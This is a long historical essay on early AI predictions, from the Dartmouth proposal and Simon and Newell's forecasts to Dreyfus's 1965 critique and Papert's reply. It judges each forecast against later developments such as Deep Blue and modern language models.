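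Each organiser also attached his own research plan. Shannon proposed to start with simple machines in simple environments and work up in easy stages, though he noted that people tend to picture machines proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions on the model before acting. He called his existing scheme very tentative and hoped to have a design nearly ready for programming by the summer. McCarthy planned to look for an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as people can in English. Rochester wanted to make machines show originality, either by copying the brain or by writing programs for problems that demand it. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually but did not know "how many years or generations it would take".

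The 2006 *AI Magazine* reprint of McCarthy and colleagues' proposal omits these individual plans, so readers who know only the reprint miss most of the original's caution.

### Why informed people could believe it

In the 2014 study's terms, the proposal is a plan backed by expert judgement and the outside view. The organisers' records were impressive. Rochester and another engineer had designed the IBM 701, a large computer in wide use. Shannon had founded information theory, proposed a chess program and built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze for a goal. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and McCarthy had worked on the theory of computation.

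AI's founders also had recent successes to extrapolate from, in logic and information theory as well as in computing. Since computers could already do skilled mathematics, tasks people find easier seemed likely to follow. Researchers later found that the order of difficulty is often reversed for computers, which need far more computation to see and move than to reason abstractly. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, and nobody had formulated it in 1955.

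Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they were guessing at the organisers' outside view. McCarthy described a more specific comparison in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), where he recalled hearing of a RAND Corporation summer study on a defence topic that people judged a success. He had thought that several people working full time on AI for a summer might make similar progress. If his memory was right, he was comparing AI with other summer projects as well as with technical problems he and his colleagues had already solved. One successful study is a very small sample, and a defence question that experts can settle by pooling what they know may have little in common with an unsolved scientific problem.

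A careful reader in 1955 had some grounds for doubt. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the early successes with formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

The organisers' expertise also matched the task less closely than their reputations suggest. They knew what computers could do but had little experience of making them do anything intelligent. Rochester reported in his own plan that his simulations of nerve nets had not produced a way to solve problems requiring originality. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky "had theories". He recalled that the only people at the workshop with results from running programs were Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, and the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon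 and Cliff Shaw, none of whom was an organiser.

### The summer of 1956 and the verdict on the proposal

The workshop did not go as planned. The foundation gave $7,500, about half the request, and by McCarthy's account the money came too late for people to change their summer plans. Some invitees never came, and most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the workshop fell short of the plan mainly because the participants largely stuck to their own research agendas. He remembered no real joint work, and nobody wrote a report.

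The organisers had predicted what a selected group could do by working together for a summer, but no group worked together as planned. The workshop is therefore weak evidence about whether the prediction was right. However, larger and better-funded groups made slow progress over the next decade, which suggests that two months of cooperation would not have changed much.

The meeting did produce some useful work. Newell and Simon showed their Logic Theory Machine, which found proofs in symbolic logic. Minsky suggested that a program for geometry could save effort by trying to prove only statements that are true in a diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy got the idea of programs that manipulate lists of symbols from Newell and Simon, and in 1958 he began to turn it into the programming language Lisp. He also proposed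 alpha-beta pruning after seeing a colleague's chess program. With this method, a program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered.

McCarthy called the workshop's direct scientific result "meager", though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences. When the founders met again in 2006, he said that the workshop's symbolic role in establishing the field had mattered more than its specific results, which he had not expected, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. He added that human-level AI was more likely to come from individual basic research than from programmes recommended by committees.

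The proposal's prediction is too vague to be badly wrong, though Armstrong and colleagues judged its predictions "very wrong" because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers had claimed. Their verdict is fair if the organisers meant that machines would be using language and improving themselves by the autumn of 1956. But the organisers wrote only of a significant advance on at least one problem, and they didn't define "significant". A generous assessor could count the geometry prover as that advance, a few years late, while a strict one could object that it solved textbook exercises and didn't show how to make a machine form concepts in general.

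The expectation behind the proposal clearly failed. McCarthy wrote in 2006 that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, and said at a conference that year that AI had turned out harder than he and his colleagues thought. However, he did not put that hope in the proposal, and the 2014 study's rule is to judge only the original text. The study also faults the organisers for not saying that some parts of the programme might prove hard, but Rochester did say so in his remark about years or generations.

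Armstrong and colleagues also wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed the tasks "even today". This is now out of date for language, as Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment showed. For problems once reserved for humans, the remark was already doubtful in 2014, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Whether it holds for self-improvement depends on how the term is defined. Samuel's checkers program improved with practice in the 1950s, but in 2026 people still disagree about how close AI systems are to designing better successors without human direction.

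Language models also complicate the founding conjecture. Engineers trained artificial neural networks on text, and the networks learned to use English even though nobody could write a precise description of how to do so. Neural networks were on the Dartmouth list, and Minsky had built one. But in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks, and funding for neural network research nearly disappeared afterward.

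The organisers conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but like Turing, they thought programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware. The size of the 2025 language models is evidence against that view.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Newell and Simon stayed at Dartmouth for only a few days, but McCarthy called them the stars of the show. They soon made much bolder predictions than the organisers had. On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management decisions. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

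Simon and Newell argued that computers had so far handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, and that most important decisions are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, not numbers. People solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to, and Simon and Newell believed they had begun to program computers to do the same. Their evidence appears in the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another designed small electric motors, one played a "pretty fair" game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. They warned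 that there were still very few successful examples.

They based four predictions for the next ten years on these developments and the speed of research. The table lists each prediction with the later event that matched it most closely and the delay, counted from November 1967.

| Forecast | Closest match | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 | About 30 years |
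| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | About 29 years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | David Cope's composing programs, by the 1990s | Roughly 25 years |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or of statements about them | None | Unfulfilled |

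None of the four predictions came true within ten years, and those about chess and mathematics took about forty. The events matched to them in the table also don't quite fit. Deep Blue won a match against the champion but never held the title. EQP proved a theorem about the laws of logic but did not discover it, since a mathematician had proposed it in the 1930s. Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to like the music, and they already had one competent judge who found the Illinois pieces interesting. Computer models became an established tool in psychology, but most theories in the field still take other forms.

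Chess shows how far a promising start can be from the finished result. A typical game has eighty turns with about thirty legal moves at each, so a program that examined everything would face 30^80 possible games, or roughly 10^118. Heuristics and pruning reduce that number enormously, but not enough for the computers of the 1960s. Around 1962, halfway to the deadline, what was probably the best program yet written sometimes did well against quite good players who started without a queen or gave it a similar advantage. Conversable Economist points out that Deep Blue won after many doublings of computing power.

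Some early researchers also expected success at chess to lead to success at everything else. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought that whoever understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue's victory fulfilled the chess forecast, but the machine could do nothing else, which undermined this reason for caring about the forecast. McCarthy remarked in 2006 that chess programs do not know that they are chess programs.

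Simon did not accept that he had been wrong. In September 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He added, "Some people never seem to learn." He did not explain what he counted as success. If he meant that computers would one day do most of these things, the record supports him, but he had told his audience in 1957 that they would do them within ten years.

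Simon and Newell also made a wider claim in the talk, that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They gave no date, so the claim can't be checked against a deadline.

### Minsky and Good

Minsky's early forecasts were about general intelligence, and they grew more confident. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it might. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. A generation is 25 or 30 years, so this forecast came due in the 1990s, and it failed on any reasonable reading. By then computers could play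 superb chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, changed his forecast several times and put error margins on his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. He made the guess conditional on somebody building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", able to far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

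Good's central estimate was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970. The two estimates were for different milestones, since a useful artificial brain need not be ultraintelligent, but he expected the useful machine to set off an "explosion" by designing better ones. Giving margins was good practice, but his were badly calibrated. The later of the two ranges ended in 2004, long before any machine fitted his definition of ultraintelligence.

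Good noted in 1962 that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one that could not play draughts at all. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. This argument is close to what was named Moravec's paradox decades later. Although Good saw that the abilities people share with animals might be the hard part, he still expected the whole job to take 16 years.

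### Two quotations to handle with care

In 1960 Simon made one of the most quoted predictions of this period, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". It is still quoted without the surrounding passage. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, for example, leaves that passage out and dates the prediction 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

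Muehlhauser shows that Simon went on, in the original passage, to discuss which jobs people would keep. Simon expected them to retain their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI.

This context changes less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can keep one even when machines are better at everything. If a machine is a hundred times better than a person at bookkeeping and twice as good at digging, it still makes economic sense for the machine to keep the books and the person to dig. Simon opened the sentence about "any work" with "technologically" and the next with "economically", so he seems to have meant both the technical claim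 and the economic one. The context shows that he did not predict the end of human employment, but his claim about what machines would be able to do had plainly failed by 1980.

The other quotation deserves much more suspicion. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, and would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Armstrong and colleagues cite the article as their example of the claim that AI is just around the corner.

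Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office even though nobody had given him a demonstration. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could travel about the Moon for months laying bridges over crevices.

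Minsky protested as soon as the *Life* article appeared, years before the forecast could fail and give him an obvious reason to disown it. The quotation also conflicts with what he had published three years earlier, when he allowed a whole generation. But his later account of his views is not well supported either. In the 1997 interview he said he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest records Muehlhauser found of such a range are from 1977 for McCarthy and 1981 for Minsky, after the early hopes had already failed. McCarthy said in 1977 that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. It is safest to judge Minsky on his statements of 1961 and 1967 and leave out the *Life* quotation.

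### How widespread the optimism was

After reading several histories and tracing many predictions to their originals, Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it. The later date is approximate, as some historians place the end of this optimism in 1966, when an American advisory committee reported that no useful machine translation was in sight, and others in 1973, when James Lighthill's report led the British government to end most of its support. The historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", but Muehlhauser's sources agreed that by the early to middle 1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task.

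Popular accounts tend to compress this history. Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, writes that after the workshop failed to deliver, AI was dismissed as a pipe dream and its funding dried up. The funding cuts that historians usually describe came 10 to 17 years after the workshop. When McCarthy and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory in 1958, two years after it, they met with enthusiasm. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* also notes that researchers did not just predict "twenty years" every year, citing a 1972 survey in which only about a quarter of respondents expected human-level systems within 20 years.

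Even at the peak, not everyone shared the famous optimists' views. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and a researcher who expected slow progress had little reason to publish a date. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He said that even after people and computers had learned to work closely together, it might take another 10 years, or 500, for machines to do such thinking alone. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was also expressing doubts by 1961.

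At a panel discussion that year, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet, without giving a date, that an IBM 704, a computer then in use, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. Pierce was not persuaded, and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

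Muehlhauser tried to estimate how he would have reacted. If he had studied for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's attack on the field. But he made this estimate in 2016, when he already knew who had been right.

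## Dreyfus's 1965 critique and the replies to it

Muehlhauser thinks Hubert Dreyfus's critique might have talked him out of the early optimism about AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Through Stuart, RAND recruited Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a consultant to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon headed. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) likened AI researchers to alchemists, who had got quicksilver out of what seemed to be dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

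Dreyfus backed the insult with an argument that AI research had stalled after its early successes. He thought that people avoid the difficulties that had stalled it by using abilities that programs lack, and that these abilities give people access to information a digital computer cannot take in.

### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus opened with Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts, which had two years left, and compared them with progress in four areas. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board in 1956. By 1965, the only improvement he could find was that machines could play on the full eight-by-eight board, though badly. The chess program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had described in 1958 lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

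Problem solving had followed a similar course. Newell, Shaw and Simon's logic program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* by 1957. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, repeatedly reduced the difference between the current state and the goal, and could solve simple puzzles. But in 1962 Newell acknowledged that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Gelernter, who had built the geometry prover, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

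Translation was the most expensive disappointment. Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Pattern-recognition programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but nearly all of them relied on people to choose which features to look for. Dreyfus admitted that this area had had no easy early successes, so his pattern of early success followed by disappointment fits only three of his four cases.

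Dreyfus also checked the reported successes. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus found that Pappus had already announced the proof around AD 300.

### The abilities Dreyfus thought programs lacked

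Dreyfus named a human ability that he thought explained the trouble in each area. In chess it was fringe consciousness, the ability to take account of information without attending to it. He quoted a player who, while thinking aloud, noticed that an opposing rook was undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He thought cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to it. The player then began "counting out" possible moves, which was all the programs did.

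People solving a problem can tell what is essential to it from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program that first solved a simplified version of a logic problem. To simplify the problem, they sorted the twelve permitted rules into eight essential ones, which change an expression a lot, and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they did this sorting before the program started, so the programmers had supplied the insight themselves.

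Dreyfus argued that translation needs ambiguity tolerance, the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might correctly stand a mile away. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from the machine translation expert Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and he thought it absurd to suggest giving a computer a universal encyclopedia.

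Dreyfus associated pattern recognition with perspicuous grouping, an ability that combines the other three. A person can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no list of traits covers all Cézannes.

Researchers expected programs to acquire these abilities because they assumed that people also think in small, definite steps, many of them unconscious. Dreyfus called this the associationist assumption and considered the evidence for it circular. Newell and Simon had compared a run of the General Problem Solver with a record of a person solving the same problem aloud, and they claimed a complete explanation "with five exceptions". He argued that they could treat the exceptions as minor only by assuming in advance that thinking works the way their program did.

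### Two claims of different strength

Dreyfus made one claim about the methods of his time and another about digital computers as such. He wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would go, but that the recent slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". He then argued that a boundary exists in any case, near or far, because a digital computer can handle only information that is definite and comes in separate pieces. He gave three reasons why everyday information is different:

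- The number of facts that might matter has no limit. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but it might be decisive that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.
- Sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones is itself a problem. If a second program does the sorting for the first, it needs a third to do the same for it, and so on without end unless a person steps in.
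- The meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words. A machine that needs definite meanings would have to settle every word before it could settle any of them.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four classes. He expected programs to succeed at simple association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and at simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses or checkers. He expected only limited progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and go. The fourth class covered ordinary life, including riddles, translation and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. His table lists the kind of program suited to this class as "None".

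Dreyfus granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve the equations that describe the brain, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. He therefore did not claim that machine intelligence was logically impossible. But nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He recommended cooperation between people and computers in the short run, and "non-digital automata" in the long run. Armstrong and colleagues quote this passage as evidence that he went too far, but they omit the part about cooperation, which makes his advice look bleaker than it was.

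When Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", he meant the hardware, at least as a claim about what would be feasible. He wrote that the digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition", and that machines able to do everyday tasks "could not be digital computers". Muehlhauser thinks he meant a digital computer programmed with symbolic methods. That reading would make much of Dreyfus's report defensible, and the passage about simulating the brain gives it some support.

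### Papert's "Budget of Fallacies"

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. Seymour Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, replied at much greater length in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong almost every time and barely understanding the technical language. He also objected that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and did not care how bad the arguments were, though he said he was not debating the conclusions themselves.

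Papert complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early experiments reprinted in anthologies. The complaint is partly fair, since 11 of the 43 references in Dreyfus's report are to a single anthology, *Computers and Thought* (1963), or to papers in it. But Dreyfus also cited Newell's internal RAND memos, Oettinger's 1963 survey and articles from 1964, so he was not as out of date as Papert suggested.

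Dreyfus's loss at chess was more embarrassing. He had written in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess", and in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Papert wrote that the machine won effortlessly while Dreyfus's paper was in press, presumably meaning an article of September 1967. Mac Hack also won tournament games against amateurs that year, which is better evidence than its win over Dreyfus. These results show that chess programs had not stopped improving, but not that Dreyfus was wrong about how people play. It took thirty more years for a program to beat the world champion in a match.

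Papert's criticism of Dreyfus's understanding of programming is strong. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find a fact only by going through a list item by item. If the list is sorted, a program can look at the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the answer and repeat, which takes about 20 steps for a million items. This answers the worry about long lists, but not the harder question in the horse-racing example of how the program determines what to look up. Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus took difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all programs.

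In his best objection, Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had mentioned newer and faster machines in a single sentence and then drawn conclusions about every digital computer. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung phone released in 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran some of the programs Dreyfus discussed.

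Papert was less convincing when he defended his colleagues. Dreyfus had accused Simon and others of hiding their difficulties, a charge weakened by the fact that he took many of those difficulties from their own papers. But Papert replied that Simon could more easily be accused of underestimating AI in public, and by then the deadline for Simon's chess forecast had passed. Papert also denied that AI was stagnating. He said that what looked like stagnation to an amateur was a maturing field, in which specialists worked on separate technical problems, as they do in aviation. That may have been true of chess, but the American advisory committee's 1966 report on machine translation suggests that work in that area had stagnated.

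### How the claims turned out

Armstrong and colleagues class Dreyfus's critique with issues and metastatements. They call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and often right for the right reasons, but think he pushed them to extremes. As counterexamples, they cite programs that could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages intelligibly and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The table lists the critique's main claims and gives a score for each at three dates.

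| Claim | By 1970 | By 2000 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls after early success | Right for translation, wrong for chess | Right for several approaches | Wrong as a lasting limit |
| There will always be chess games that people can win and machines cannot | Right | Still right, narrowly | Wrong in practice |
| Programs cannot translate well or recognise varied patterns | Right | Mostly right | Wrong |
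| People do not think by the methods the programs used | Plausible | Right for chess | Right for chess |
| People and computers should work together in the short run | Little evidence | Right | Right in many jobs, no longer in chess |
| Everyday tasks need non-digital machines | No evidence | Some evidence against | Wrong |

The claim about chess was gradually proved wrong. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov, but he won one of the six games, so in 2000 people could still win some games against the best machines. By 2026 even the world champion has no realistic hope of beating the strongest programs. Dreyfus had called the limits of calculation in chess only a practical objection, but he also argued that attempts to define terms such as "danger" precisely enough for a program would be circular. Deep Blue needed no such definition, because it examined around 200 million positions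 a second and could detect most dangers by calculating the moves that followed.

Deep Blue therefore supports Dreyfus's account of human players but refutes his forecast for machines. A person who considers fewer than 100 positions is playing differently from Deep Blue, but the program didn't have to play like a person to win. Armstrong and colleagues count Dreyfus's distrust of heuristics as a minor error, but in chess it looks more justified than that. He noted that programs without heuristics had done at least as well wherever anyone had compared them. In the 1970s, chess programmers made rapid progress after they stopped trying to make the machine pick out a few promising moves, as a person would, and let it search nearly all of them.

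In the other areas Dreyfus was right for longer. Machine translation was still clumsy in 2000. By then, though, banks were already using neural networks on digital computers to read handwritten amounts on cheques, which was early evidence against the claim that recognizing varied patterns requires non-digital machines. Anyone who had said in 1965 that AI was possible but would take a long time would have much the same results in the table's last column.

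### Later readings and Dreyfus's own restatements

Historians of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Muehlhauser got the impression from Pamela McCorduck's history that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that researchers had rightly ignored him. Daniel Crevier and Harvey Newquist were much kinder. Muehlhauser expected to agree with McCorduck because he had low hopes for a critique of AI by a continental philosopher. After reading Dreyfus's report, he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He presented this as an impression and did not argue for it in detail.

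Crevier thought that researchers might have acted on some of the criticisms much sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. A politer report might have made them more careful about their forecasts, but it probably would have given them little new to build. Licklider had already proposed cooperation between people and computers in 1960, and nobody knew how to build the non-digital machines that Dreyfus wanted in the long run.

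In 1972 Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Its title kept the emphasis on limits, but he later told McCorduck that he had never said AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this as a reinterpretation in hindsight. His claim is accurate about logical possibility, because he had conceded in 1965 that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, but it is misleading about what he expected from digital computers.

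In 1988 the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described two schools of AI. One treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic. The other simulated the interactions of neurons, took learning as its model and used statistics. Both schools used digital computers, so the contrast was now between two ways of programming rather than two kinds of machine. The 1988 theory is better than the one in the 1965 report, but it cannot improve the earlier report's score.

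### Whether an outsider beat the insiders

Dreyfus was more accurate than Simon and Newell about timing. He was an outsider by training, but much of his evidence came from researchers in the field. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had already given up on high-quality automatic translation. His account of pattern recognition relied on a survey by Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that AI would remain "tainted with artifice" until programs could generate their own features. Dreyfus added the comparison between areas of research and a theory of why they had all run into trouble.

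Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, had expressed similar doubts at a panel discussion in 1961, four years before the report. He said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, but that it might be very slow and that somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He contrasted the precise wiring of computers with the seemingly random connections in the brain, which keeps working when many parts fail. Computers also did one small operation at a time, while large numbers of neurons are active together. He thought that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer", in which no component has a simple job that anyone could describe.

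Dreyfus quoted this passage and wrongly credited Shannon with seeing that a discrete machine, by its nature, cannot cope with ambiguity. Shannon had described how such a computer might be organised and had not ruled out digital components, but Dreyfus changed Shannon's "may" to "must" in the report's conclusion.

In 1963 Shannon also predicted remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time unless knowledge of the brain improved greatly, because the simulations had a few thousand neurons at most and he put the brain's total at ten billion. He thought good translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, and that the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Apart from the optimism about heuristics, which the following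 twenty years only partly justified, these statements have proved more accurate than either Simon's or Dreyfus's. They are also vaguer, and Shannon gave no date for human-level AI.

The 2014 study presents the choice in 1965 as whether to trust the experts or an outsider with no relevant qualifications. But Muehlhauser notes that Shannon's reputation was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's at the time, so Shannon's remarks could have led a cautious reader to doubt the optimists without trusting a philosopher.

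Trusting an outsider like Dreyfus would have been risky, as the librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book criticizing AI shows. Taube argued that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser, who gave up on the book after four chapters, objects that Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. Taube also argued that computers cannot translate because translation needs intuition, which they cannot have, since the elements of two languages do not match one to one. This resembles Dreyfus's point about ambiguity, but Taube supported it mainly by appealing to Gödel again. He then seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers.

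Taube and Dreyfus both correctly expected the optimists to fail. Bad arguments led to the same conclusion, so being right doesn't show whose argument was better. Dreyfus stands out for his reasons, such as his analysis of why translation needs knowledge of the world.

### Fame and the stopped clock

When Armstrong posted the Dreyfus case online, in *AI prediction case study 2*, a reader called Dreyfus a "stopped clock". The reader compared him to a program that sorts items into two classes by always answering "A". If 75 per cent of the items belong to class A, the program scores 75 per cent without having learned anything. Likewise, someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will do well as long as progress is slow. The reply was that Dreyfus had also explained why the optimists were wrong, at a time when most experts disagreed with him.

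The 1965 report contains some positive predictions. Dreyfus expected progress on simple formal tasks and correctly predicted that a chess player who could use a machine to check variations would be "a formidable opponent". But his four classes of task gave nearly the same forecasts as assuming that nothing would change, because computers in 1965 could already do most of the tasks he thought suitable for them and had failed at most of those he ruled out.

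Dreyfus was well known before anybody could tell how most of his predictions would turn out, so their success alone does not explain his fame. Papert was already writing a long reply in January 1968, and complained that many people admired Dreyfus's papers. The quarrel with the researchers presumably also made Dreyfus better known. Later events affected what he was famous for. If a computer had become world chess champion in 1967, writers would probably cite him for a failed prediction, alongside the Boeing engineer who thought nobody would build a bigger plane.

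The 2014 study chose famous predictions, and critics who were wrong or who argued as badly as Taube are less likely to become famous for their insight. Dreyfus's partial success is therefore very weak evidence of how often outsiders do better than experts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that most outsider predictions are wrong. They suggest only that researchers in 1965 should have allowed that Dreyfus might be right about some things, and watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued.

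### What neural networks imply for the two claims

The language models in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment support Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the 1960s. The models misled many interrogators in typed conversations, and they had not learned to do this from a mechanical dictionary and a set of grammatical rules. Dreyfus had written that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a natural language was "to program it to learn about the world". But he did not expect this to work, because he thought learning a language already required abilities that computers lacked.

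Dreyfus's claim about digital computers was wrong. Language models run on digital chips, and everything they process is a string of bits. He mistakenly assumed that a machine that handles definite symbols must also assign them definite meanings. Papert made this objection in 1968, calling the argument a pun and pointing out that *x* can be definite as a symbol while its value as a number remains open.

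A language model treats words in a similar way. It represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates many times using the words that came before. In Bar-Hillel's story, the numbers for "pen" start out the same whether the word means a playpen or a writing instrument. The earlier words about a boy and his toy box then shift them towards the playpen. The model can settle one meaning without first settling all the others, so the circle that worried Dreyfus does not arise. Training has adjusted the model's billions of parameters so that knowledge about the sizes of boxes and pens affects the result, without the model searching a list of facts or anyone writing a rule.

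Dreyfus allowed for a digital simulation of a brain, but dismissed it in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations. A defender of Dreyfus could say that a neural network is this kind of imitation, but engineers built language models without those equations. The artificial neurons are a drastic simplification, and the models' abilities come from training on text. Shannon's guess about a computer in which no single part has a simple, describable job fits these networks fairly well, except that engineers produced that organisation in software on digital machines.

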